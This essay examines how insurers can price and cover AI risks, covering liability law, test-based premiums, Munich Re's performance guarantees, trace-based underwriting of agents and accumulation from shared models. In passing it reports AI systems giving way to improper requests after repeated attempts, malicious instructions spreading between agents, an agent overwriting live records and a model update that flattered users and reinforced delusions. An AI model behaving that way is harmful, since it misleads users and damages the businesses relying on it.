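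If insurers could refuse a claim merely because tests had revealed some chance of failure, businesses would have a reason to avoid testing. A policy could prevent this by stating that known error rates do not make a loss "expected" and by requiring the business to correct specific faults once it finds them.

Leung and colleagues are too quick to treat some human behaviour as intentional. They score shadow AI as failing their test because employees choose to use the unapproved tool. But an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot usually means to save time, not to leak the contract, and the employer may know nothing about it. The test better fits "AI-washing", in which a company misleads investors about its use of AI. Directors and officers (D&O) policies already exclude knowing falsehoods on any subject.

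The word "accident" matters less under an errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers mistakes in professional services. A dispute would more likely be about an exclusion for dishonest or deliberate acts, and the insurer would again have to show whose dishonesty it was.

### The case for optimism

Some legal scholars expect these problems to be manageable. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) look to existing policies and a future dedicated market to cover AI losses. They also want courts and insurers to treat AI liability in separate categories. Liability for bodily injury, for example, need not raise the same issues as other AI liability, so an unsolved problem in one area would not make the rest uninsurable.

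American courts seem to be taking a similarly piecemeal approach to AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports on a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI featured in the arguments. The researchers found that courts had relied mainly on existing legal doctrines instead of creating new rules for AI. This helps insurers, who can draw on their experience of similar claims that did not involve AI.

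The two halves of the optimists' case partly conflict. Many existing policies pay for AI losses because they don't mention AI. Once insurers sell AI cover separately, they have a reason to remove it from their older policies, and a business could lose that cover before it finds an affordable replacement. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) predicts that exclusions will accompany the new products, and compares this to cyber insurance. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly by 2020. Abraham and Sharkey first posted their essay in November 2025, two months before the ISO exclusions for generative AI became available.

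An insurer that pays a claim under an old policy also does not necessarily understand the risk. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Insurers that have been covering AI without charging for it may stop doing so once the claims arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, Henson (2026) agrees that growing litigation will create demand for new products, but argues that internet businesses already have gaps in their cover and need specialised insurance for injuries caused by algorithms.

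The history of cyber insurance is good evidence that an AI insurance market will form despite poor ratings on Berliner's criteria. It is weaker evidence that the market will offer frontier developers enough coverage. Thousands of policies with limits of a few million dollars each could add up to a large business, but a company with one of those policies would still be mostly uninsured against a billion-dollar claim.

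### How liability law changes insurability

An insurer that covers liability has to predict how courts will decide claims as well as how AI systems will behave. In *The insurability of AI-related risks*, Li and Faure (2025) find that new European Union legislation can help insurers assess AI risks, but can also make those risks less foreseeable by adding legal uncertainty, doubt about what caused a loss, adverse selection and moral hazard.

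According to Jia and colleagues' summary, the benefits come from clear legal definitions, specific duties for AI businesses and presumptions that a system was defective or caused the harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives a patient a low priority and the patient's condition worsens. The patient would normally have to prove that the system caused the injury, which may be impossible if nobody can explain its decision. A presumption of causation instead requires the company to prove that the system did not cause it. The insurer then has a better idea of who will lose the case, but it also has to pay some claims that would previously have failed. Detailed records of its system's decisions give a company a better chance of defending itself. Unless the insurer can tell which companies keep such records, it faces adverse selection.

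Stricter liability can make insurance harder to get. Many American scholars of tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, think that AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence in most cases. They therefore favour strict enterprise liability, under which businesses that sell AI would pay for the injuries it causes even if they had not been careless. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that this reasoning neglects the cost of insurance. Geistfeld argues that the rule would make injury insurance dramatically more expensive and could therefore harm the people it is supposed to protect. An easier lawsuit does little for a victim if the company has no insurance and too little money to pay.

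Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the availability of insurance to inform decisions about how much liability is reasonable. Courts would need to apply this idea carefully. If they reduced a developer's liability because no insurer would cover its system, they would be most lenient with the developers whose systems insurers trust least.

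## How an insurer can price a system with no loss history

A motor insurer sets its prices largely by dividing the number of claims it received by the number of cars it covered, adjusting for the cost of repairs, and assuming that next year's drivers will resemble last year's. This estimate is unreliable until the insurer has seen a fairly large number of claims. If claims arrive independently, an insurer that has seen 100 can estimate their true frequency to within about 20% either way, with 95% confidence. For an insurer that has seen only four, the 95% confidence range for the expected number of claims is one to ten.

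Most AI insurers are closer to the second position. In the trade opinion piece *Insurers are using AI*, Arnold tells Australian insurers that "there is no useful loss history" and advises them to base prices on a system's safeguards.

Waiting for claims to accumulate may not help much either. According to Trout and colleagues, useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents can handle tasks about eight times as long after a year. By the time the data arrives, the policyholder may also have switched to another model or allowed its agent to issue refunds.

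Insurers have priced risks with little claims history before. Trout and colleagues note that the pricing of nuclear power insurance was remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very limited data. Nuclear insurers have also long varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' assessments of a plant's safety.

### Test results in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. Their schematic formula is:

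premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one incident. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give dollar amounts, so the insurer can start from similar losses that did not involve AI. A chatbot that leaks customer records, for example, may cost its owner about as much as an employee who does the same. The insurer can also commission red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. This shows that a failure can be at least as bad as the worst one the testers cause. Trout and colleagues say it also puts an upper bound on severity, but a cleverer attacker might cause a worse failure.

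Probability is how often the system fails per unit of use. The insurer estimates it from performance evaluations, which run the system through realistic versions of its ordinary work and count the failures. Unlike past claims, these tests measure the version in use now. They can also distinguish between two products built on the same model, which an industry-wide claims table would average together.

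Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's revenue or size, but a large firm might use AI only to summarise a few documents while a small one runs thousands of customer conversations a day. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count the requests sent to the model, much as some motor insurers track how far and how well their customers drive. Data from AIUC's partners suggest that usage changes abruptly when a company moves from a pilot to full production. If that happens partway through a policy, a fixed annual premium will be far too low.

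The remaining terms adjust this estimate. The system specification factor lowers the price for better-designed systems. For instance, a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the instructions that control the agent gives a firmer guarantee than one that only estimates whether a message is an attack. The sector factor makes cover more expensive in finance than in stock control. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one fault hits many policyholders at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin adds the insurer's profit, though a real insurer would also have to recover its expenses, including the cost of the tests.

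Insurers will find it difficult to decide how large the adjustments should be. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, but nobody has enough AI claims data to show that a particular filter deserves 25% off rather than 5%. The insurer could also count the filter's effect twice. If it tested the agent with the filter on, the measured failure rate already reflects the filter, and a further discount would make the premium too low.

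### A premium from 3,000 conversations

Suppose a bank's voice agent completes 3,000 test conversations, drawn at random from the kinds of calls it will receive, without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails in a fraction p of all conversations, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent fails in no more than 0.1% of conversations. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

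The rest of the example uses invented figures. The agent handles 2 million conversations a year, one failure in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $10,000. The insurer takes 10% off for good design, adds 20% because the customer is a bank and another 10% for accumulation, and wants a 10% profit margin. Together these adjustments multiply the expected loss by 1.32.

| | 3,000 clean tests | 30,000 clean tests |
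|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Failures a year | 2,000 | 200 |
| Claims a year | 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Insurance premium | $264,000 | $26,400 |

The agent is the same in both columns, but the bank pays less in the second because the insurer is less uncertain. The argument for a verification advantage depends on this saving.

An insurer could base its price on its average estimate of the failure rate instead of the upper bound. If it began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, that average after 3,000 tests without a failure would be about one failure in 3,000 conversations, for an expected loss of about $67,000. A competitor might base its price on that figure. But a single failure during the 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the expected loss from $200,000 to about $316,000.

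The tests, however careful, don't measure the other two numbers. Many customers who get a wrong answer may never notice it, and some who notice won't complain, so one claim per 100 failures is a guess. If the true figure were one in 20, the expected loss would be up to $1 million.

### What the tests can miss

The calculation also depends on the test conversations resembling the real ones. Suppose the testers left out an unusual kind of call, such as queries about a dead relative's account, that makes up 1% of the total. If the agent fails in 10% of those calls, it will produce 2,000 extra failures a year and $200,000 in claims. That is ten times the maximum inferred from 30,000 clean tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. Trout and colleagues also warn that an AI system that first refuses an improper request often gives way by the tenth attempt, so single-question tests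 will make it look safer than it is.

Tests also go out of date. If the bank adopts a new version of the model, the 3,000 clean conversations describe a system no longer in use. Performance can change even if the model doesn't. In a 2023 presentation to a reinsurance seminar, Jascha Prosiegel, who underwrites AI risks at Munich Re, described two ways this can happen. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a bank that trained its agent on calls from existing customers opens it to the public. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a falling market lowers the price of a house. The podcast Data Science Conversations cites AI valuation systems that lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust to such a fall.

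Attackers make the failure rate itself unstable, because they repeat whatever works and may tell others. A trick that nobody tried in 3,000 tests could account for thousands of calls in a week. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly, for instance every three months, with the latest attack methods, but they accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

Testing is least useful for rare, very large losses. If one conversation in a billion leads to a $20 million lawsuit, 2 million conversations a year add $40,000 to the expected annual loss, twice as much as all the ordinary failures in the second column of the table. To rule out such a rate by the same method, the insurer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. It can instead limit the policy to $1 million per claim. The lawsuit risk then adds only $2,000 to the insurer's expected annual loss,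 and the bank would bear the other $19 million of any such lawsuit.

### Munich Re's guarantee on measured performance

Munich Re avoids some of these problems by insuring something narrower. It covered its first AI system, an anti-fraud model, in 2018 and its first language model in 2019. The simplest version of its aiSure product backs a seller's performance guarantee, as with the mortgage-screening tool in the previous section. Carrier Management (2022) describes a policy for TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of an electric car's battery from a continuously updated simulation instead of a physical test. TWAICE guarantees that the estimates are accurate, and Munich Re insures that guarantee.

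The company also sells aiSure to businesses that want to insure against their own losses from AI, and it offers cover for legal liability. Other insurers distribute the product. The Royal Gazette reports that Mosaic Insurance offers up to €15 million of cover, which pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told the newspaper that the target is set separately for each risk, based on the model and on what its seller has promised.

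Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. Underwriters first study how the developer built, monitors and updates the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. According to Prosiegel's presentation, they examine stress tests and check how much the results vary over time and between subsets of cases. An average error rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate for one group of customers.

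Emerj explains that Munich Re uses this to estimate a probability distribution for the chosen performance measure, which describes how far results are likely to stray from their average. Munich Re uses the distribution to set the guaranteed level. The premium then depends on the model's quality and stability. Prosiegel summarises the insured risk as "errors above expectation".

The mortgage-screening tool shows why a stable error rate matters. Its insurer paid $40 for each error beyond 2,000 a year, which was 2% of 100,000 documents. Suppose two such tools both average 1.5% errors, and their yearly rates follow a bell curve around that average. If the first tool's rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, it is very unlikely to exceed 2%, and the insurer's expected payout is about $16 a year. If the second tool's rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the expected payout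 is about $1,670. An insurer that looked only at average accuracy would charge both sellers the same premium.

Each checked document is an observation, so this method can draw on thousands of them before the first claim. The insurer also doesn't have to guess how many errors lead to lawsuits. Munich Re says on its *aiSure* page that the product suits frequent, small losses, which are also the kind that tests measure best.

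The method needs a reliable way to decide what counts as an error. A technician can test a battery, and a card company eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. It is harder to say whether a chatbot's financial advice was wrong or merely not the best available. Michael Berger, who has led Munich Re's AI insurance team, told Computer Weekly that the company regards a hallucination as an error, a type of risk it already knew from other AI systems. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about fares, because somebody can look up the fare, but less so for one that drafts legal arguments.

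Even with a well-measured error rate, an insurer has to convert errors into money. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, do this for a system that diagnoses Covid-19. A healthy patient who tests positive has to quarantine, and they value the loss as the days in quarantine, times the patient's daily pay, times the 20% by which productivity falls when people work from home. At $250 a day for ten days, to use invented figures, each false positive costs $500. They also note that AI can read a scan in 0.744 minutes, compared with 3.623 for a doctor, so one faulty machine could misdiagnose nearly five times as many patients in the same period. Their model includes a separate allowance for behaviour that nobody can yet predict, which the insurer would reduce as it learned more.

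Most of what is known about aiSure comes from Munich Re and its partners, who have a commercial interest in it. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* acknowledges that loss data for generative AI is limited. The performance guarantee also excludes many of the risks that would worry a bank. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under cyber and technology E&O policies.

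### Pricing an agent by what it does

A single accuracy figure is less informative for an agent that takes actions, because some mistakes are harmless and others destroy a company's data. But such an agent leaves a log of its steps, called a trace. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the agent's expected losses from its traces, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. They price each task separately, based on the customer, the task and the agent's actions, because the same command can be harmless on a test computer and ruinous in a bank.

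A program first sorts the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, deleting and making payments. It then scores each action on five qualities:

- how hard it would be to undo
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain the agent was
- when in the task it happened
- how clearly the log would connect it to a loss

Each action's score is its irreversibility score multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four scores. Reading a file has an irreversibility score of zero, so the action scores zero no matter how important the file is. A task's risk score is 60% of the average score for all its actions plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth, so that one dangerous step can outweigh many safe ones. A standard formula turns this score into a probability of loss. Fixed rules then estimate the loss from the customer's assets and apply the policy's deductible and limit. Xu and colleagues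 chose written rules over an AI judge so that customers and claims staff could check them.

In their worked example, a coding agent has to correct the way a program reads dates and then update a company's live database. It takes ten actions. Eight of them, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081. Updating the database, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. The average over all ten is 0.070, and the overall risk score is:

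0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

This corresponds to a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at about $18,327 and add 30% of it to the premium, since the insurer has to hold money for bad outcomes. They also add 5% to the expected loss and $50 for administration:

1.05 × 6,453 + 0.3 × 18,327 + 50 ≈ $12,324

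No sensible customer would pay $12,324 to insure a single task with $29,200 at stake. Xu and colleagues assume elsewhere that an engineer's review of a coding task costs $80, so the obvious alternative is to have someone review the database update before it runs. The estimated chance of loss rises from 5.9% to 22.6% at that step, which would trigger an automatic alert. Here, the calculation is more useful for deciding when to interrupt the agent than for setting a price.

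Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and on 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts to fix software. In the simulation, a flat price for all customers missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces missed it by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. When customers could leave, adverse selection pushed the flat price towards the cost of insuring the riskiest customers.

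Xu and colleagues used the real traces to compare rules for when a person should step in. For each rule, they measured the average loss that remained in the worst 5% of cases. Intervening whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool interrupted 25.7% of tasks and left an average loss of $5,018. Intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review interrupted 18.8% of tasks and left $3,069, which was 72% less than with no intervention. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but flagged 51.3% of tasks.

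The pricing result is weaker than it looks. The simulation assigned each task a hidden probability of failure, then generated the agent's actions from that probability plus random noise, so the actions were bound to be strong evidence of the probability. The trace-based price also uses what the agent did during the task, which an insurer selling a policy in advance would not know. The insurer would have to rely on traces of earlier tasks and hope that later tasks were similar.

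Xu and colleagues estimated the dollar losses from scenarios, not insurance claims, and used 31 public cases to check that the amounts were plausible. In an audit of 300 real traces, experts accepted 295 of the labels unchanged, but they fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses, and that the results are evidence about which policies work better, not final insurance rates.

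In a separate test on 5,000 real traces, the risk score based on agents' actions ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of data reached 67.6%, but its scores would be hard to explain to a customer. In a small trial on customer service tasks, the relationship sometimes reversed, and agents that did little were more likely to fail because company policy had stopped them from acting. An insurer that used the coding formula to price banks' voice agents might therefore charge the least for some of the worst performers.

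Better information did not make the simulated insurer safe. With the 30% charge for bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Increasing the charge to 100% raised that share to 79.8%, before counting capital or reinsurance. But at that price, only 51.5% of simulated tasks were still worth insuring, or 67.5% if people stepped in where doing so was worthwhile.

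The method also requires an agent with a defined role and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must track and rises steeply with the largest possible loss. An agent whose job is updating databases can build up a history of comparable tasks. They conclude that a general-purpose agent, which may do something different every day, is not insurable in this way.

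### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

An insurer that sets a price from tests also wants to know whether failures are becoming more or less common. Trout and colleagues report in an appendix that AIUC tried to build a measure for AI like road deaths per mile driven. The measure combined two indices, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages public incident reports, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent, the volume of text processed, and business spending on AI models.

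By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. When AIUC removed any single source, the fall was still between 69% and 89%. Of the 45 variations it tried by removing one or two sources, 44 showed a clear decline.

That makes the direction of the trend more credible than the size of the fall. The indices have only three yearly points, and some sources have no data for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm with harm that companies prevented, for example by banning an account. News outlets may also lose interest in AI mistakes as they become routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. Newer models also process much more text to answer the same question, so usage measured by volume of text grows faster than the amount of work done.

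The only comparison within a single company is less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's reports and actions on harmful content grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement. They call their overall conclusion "directional but not definitive", and AIUC has a commercial interest in the answer.

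Even if the 80% figure is right, insurers won't necessarily pay fewer claims, because usage grew so much faster that total incidents still nearly quadrupled. An insurer that charged by revenue or headcount could lose money even as every system it covered became more reliable.

The largest claims are growing. In 2022 the best-known failure was Air Canada's chatbot, which cost the airline CAD 812. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results. Wolf River said the statements had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026 families had filed a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

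These are mostly allegations, and courts may reject them or award much less. As cases accumulate, the biggest one also tends to be bigger even if the typical case isn't, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 1,000 is usually taller than the tallest in a crowd of ten. A more direct reason to expect larger losses is that companies are letting AI do more consequential work, and Trout and colleagues cite experiments in which agents' abilities improved faster than their reliability.

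Fewer but larger claims can be worse for an insurer even when the average cost stays the same. The bank in the earlier example could expect 20 claims of $10,000 a year, or $200,000 in total. If failures became 80% rarer but each claim cost five times as much, it could expect four claims of $50,000, for the same total. But the standard deviation of the yearly total would rise from about $45,000 to $100,000, so the insurer would need to hold more capital and charge the bank more.

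## Why shared models limit how much can be insured

Pooling works when customers suffer losses at different times, but customers who build on the same AI model may all suffer them at once. This accumulation risk limits how much cover an insurer can sell, even if it prices each customer's risk accurately.

### When a bigger pool stops helping

Suppose an insurer has n similar policies, and the yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of s. The correlation between two policies, r, is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. If every pair of policies has the same correlation, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is:

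s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

The first term, 1/n, reflects each customer's own luck and shrinks as the pool grows. The second reflects what customers have in common. It doesn't shrink, because a larger pool also has more pairs of customers whose losses move together. The result can't fall below s × √r, however many policies the insurer sells.

| Policies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
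| 10 | 31.6% of s | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 31.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 31.6% |

With 1,000 policies, a correlation of 0.1 between losses makes the average loss about ten times as variable as it would be if the policies were independent. Selling another 9,000 policies would barely reduce that variability. Even in an infinitely large pool with this correlation, the average loss would be as variable as it is across ten independent policies.

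A rare fault in a shared model can cause very large losses in a single year, even if the correlation between claims is only about 0.1. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that run customer service agents on the same model, and each claim costs $100,000. In 99 years out of 100, each business has a 2% chance of a claim. In the remaining year, a fault in the model raises that chance to 50%. The correlation between any two businesses' claims is then about 0.09. The insurer pays about $2 million in an ordinary year and about $50 million in the year of the fault.

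Claims average $2,480 per policy across all years. But European Union rules require an insurer to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200, so it must hold enough capital to pay for the fault. That is about $47,500 per policy, compared with about $1,300 if the same number of claims arrived independently. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the price before expenses rises from about $2,600 to $7,200. With ten times as many customers, the insurer would need almost the same capital per policy, and the bad year would cost $500 million.

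A large reinsurer can reduce this problem by holding AI policies alongside unrelated risks such as earthquakes and storms. This works while the worst AI loss is small compared with the rest of its business, so insurers decide in advance how much they could bear to lose from one event. An insurer prepared to lose $500 million if a popular model fails can sell ten policies with $50 million limits or 100 policies with $5 million limits, assuming every policy would pay in full. It cannot offer all 100 customers $50 million limits, however careful they are.

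### Three developers behind most business AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of businesses' use of general-purpose models, according to Trout and colleagues. If their shares were equal, two random customers would depend on the same developer at least 21% of the time, and unequal shares would raise that figure. Customers of different developers may still share a data centre, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of cloud computing.

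The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Computers failed on the same morning at airlines, banks and hospitals that had little in common except this software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand.

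A fault in an AI model could be harder to notice than a crashed computer. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then a widely used model, to be more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. An agent that gives slightly worse financial advice after an update might do so for much longer, and every business using the model would build up claims in the meantime.

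Trout and colleagues give two reasons why one developer's failure might not reach all its customers. Each developer offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup model from another developer. A backup is a good defence against an outage, which everybody notices, but it does little about plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Switching also puts customers on a different model, so an insurer that tested only the first has little idea how often the second will fail.

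Some causes of accumulation don't involve a shared supplier. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many companies' models, and malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. Agents from different companies could trigger one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. A single court ruling could also make thousands of businesses liable for something they had all been doing. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

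None of these has yet caused a major insured loss from AI. Trout and colleagues think the accumulation risk is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. CSIS is more worried. It compares the possible losses to those from terrorism or a pandemic, and says no insurer has credibly priced the risk. The two views are compatible, because a few years without a major loss are little evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. Insurers also lack the data to estimate r. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the same developers, cloud companies and tools.

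For now, some AI insurers exclude large outages at model developers. They could also exclude wrong answers that originate in the underlying model, but that exclusion would be hard to enforce. To show that the fault lay in the model rather than the product built on it, a claims investigator might have to rerun the same requests on the model alone, and would also have to check the customer's instructions to the model and any documents the system had retrieved. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the customer might never agree on the cause. If logs did show that the model was at fault, the insurer could refuse to pay for the failure that the customer was least able to prevent.

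### Limits on offer and what developers hold

CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A Munich Re spokesman gave the same upper figure for its policy in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. A large company can stack several policies into a tower, in which one insurer pays the first $50 million of a loss, another pays the next $50 million, and so on. Covering $1.5 billion would take 30 such layers. Trout and colleagues think towers could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and build shared models of catastrophes. A tower spreads one customer's loss among more companies, but it doesn't remove accumulation risk if the same reinsurers cover many of the layers.

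Frontier developers have bought more than this, though far less than they might need. OpenAI had a reported $300 million of cover when it held roughly $60 billion of investors' money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a 2025 Financial Times report. The Decoder says Anthropic was using its own resources to "help fund" its copyright settlement, so it may not have paid the whole amount itself.

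Both developers have become much richer since then. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, and the company later raised another $81 billion by listing its shares. Either company could pay a $1.5 billion settlement many times over, but the money is not set aside for people harmed by AI. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Anthropic to roughly $800 billion. After a disaster, suppliers and lenders would also seek payment.

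Putting some of the money into a captive insurer would reserve it for claims. But a captive insures only its parent, so it can't pool the risk across other companies, and unless it buys reinsurance, the developer still bears the whole loss.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning, in the registration statement it filed before its listing, that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also said that it might be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Its summary of risks, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, adds that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient".

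Companies have a reason to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, since investors may sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The warning therefore does not show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. Still, Anthropic doubted the capacity of the whole insurance industry, as well as its own ability to find an insurer. OpenAI's view is harder to establish because it filed confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

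### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, with some strain, with an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They call risks above roughly $50 billion "societal-scale", such as a widespread infrastructure failure or a biological weapons attack, and private markets can hardly insure these. Both thresholds are rules of thumb. Two American schemes for other extreme risks show how the cost might be divided.

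The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and amended several times since, governs compensation for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million. Reactor operators then share the next $13 billion, whichever of them caused the accident, and they pay most of it only after an accident happens. Trout and colleagues assign everything above that to the government, though the Act sets no amount and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. An accident that caused $20 billion of harm would leave about $6.5 billion for Congress to deal with.

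The terrorism scheme came after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers that had covered terrorism without charging for it rushed to exclude it. Many loans required borrowers to have this insurance, so its disappearance stalled large construction projects and grounded airlines until the government intervened. In 2002 Congress created a backstop that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large enough attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, and the scheme caps total payments at $100 billion a year.

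Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy", which slightly overstates the case, because the Treasury can recover some of its money through later charges on policyholders. But there is no equivalent of the reactor operators' $13 billion to cover losses between the insurers' share and the taxpayer's. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages. It describes the plan as modelled on Price-Anderson in one place and on the terrorism scheme in another. The choice matters because AI developers would pay for the middle layer under the first model and might pay nothing under the second.

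One way to organise that middle layer is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and Trout and colleagues propose another for frontier AI developers. The members would insure each other and pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone. Each would also have a reason to watch the others, because it would pay for their mistakes. The nuclear industry's mutual relies on inspections for the same reason.

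A mutual of AI developers would diversify risk poorly because it would have too few members. The United States has more than 90 operating nuclear reactors, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. With five members whose losses were independent, the standard deviation of the average loss would still be 45% of s, the standard deviation of one member's loss. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be 53%. The members' wealth would have to make up for the lack of diversification. Splitting $13 billion among five developers would cost each $2.6 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic could afford. Members would also have to reveal their systems' weaknesses to an insurer partly owned by their competitors.

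Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up the full amount of cover in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if the specified disaster happens. This makes the bonds an expensive way to insure. They supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors would also still need somebody to assess the AI risk.

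Changes to liability law could also reduce accumulation. If a model causes an accident, victims might sue its developer, the company that built a product on it and hundreds of deployers. An insurer that covers them all could face claims on every policy. Nuclear law instead channels liability to the reactor operator, so one company buys the cover and its suppliers don't need their own. Channeling liability would be harder for AI, because a deployer's careless setup may matter as much as the model.

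### Compulsory cover and moral hazard

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers will not buy enough catastrophe cover unless governments make them. Trout, who works for AIUC, wants to require cover only from a few major developers and only for catastrophic losses, leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. The rules would encourage a specialised insurer or mutual, and would stop developers from meeting the requirement with a captive that insures only its parent.

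A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer would bear only $100 million of it. A safety measure that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would not adopt it.

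Insurance corrects this only if the policy limit exceeds the developer's own wealth. A compulsory $13 billion policy would not make a company with $130 billion answerable for anything it couldn't already pay. For the richest developers, the case for compulsory cover therefore depends more on Trout's other arguments. Developers are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and some of the benefits of safety research go to competitors. An insurer with its own money at stake might demand precautions that such a developer would skip.

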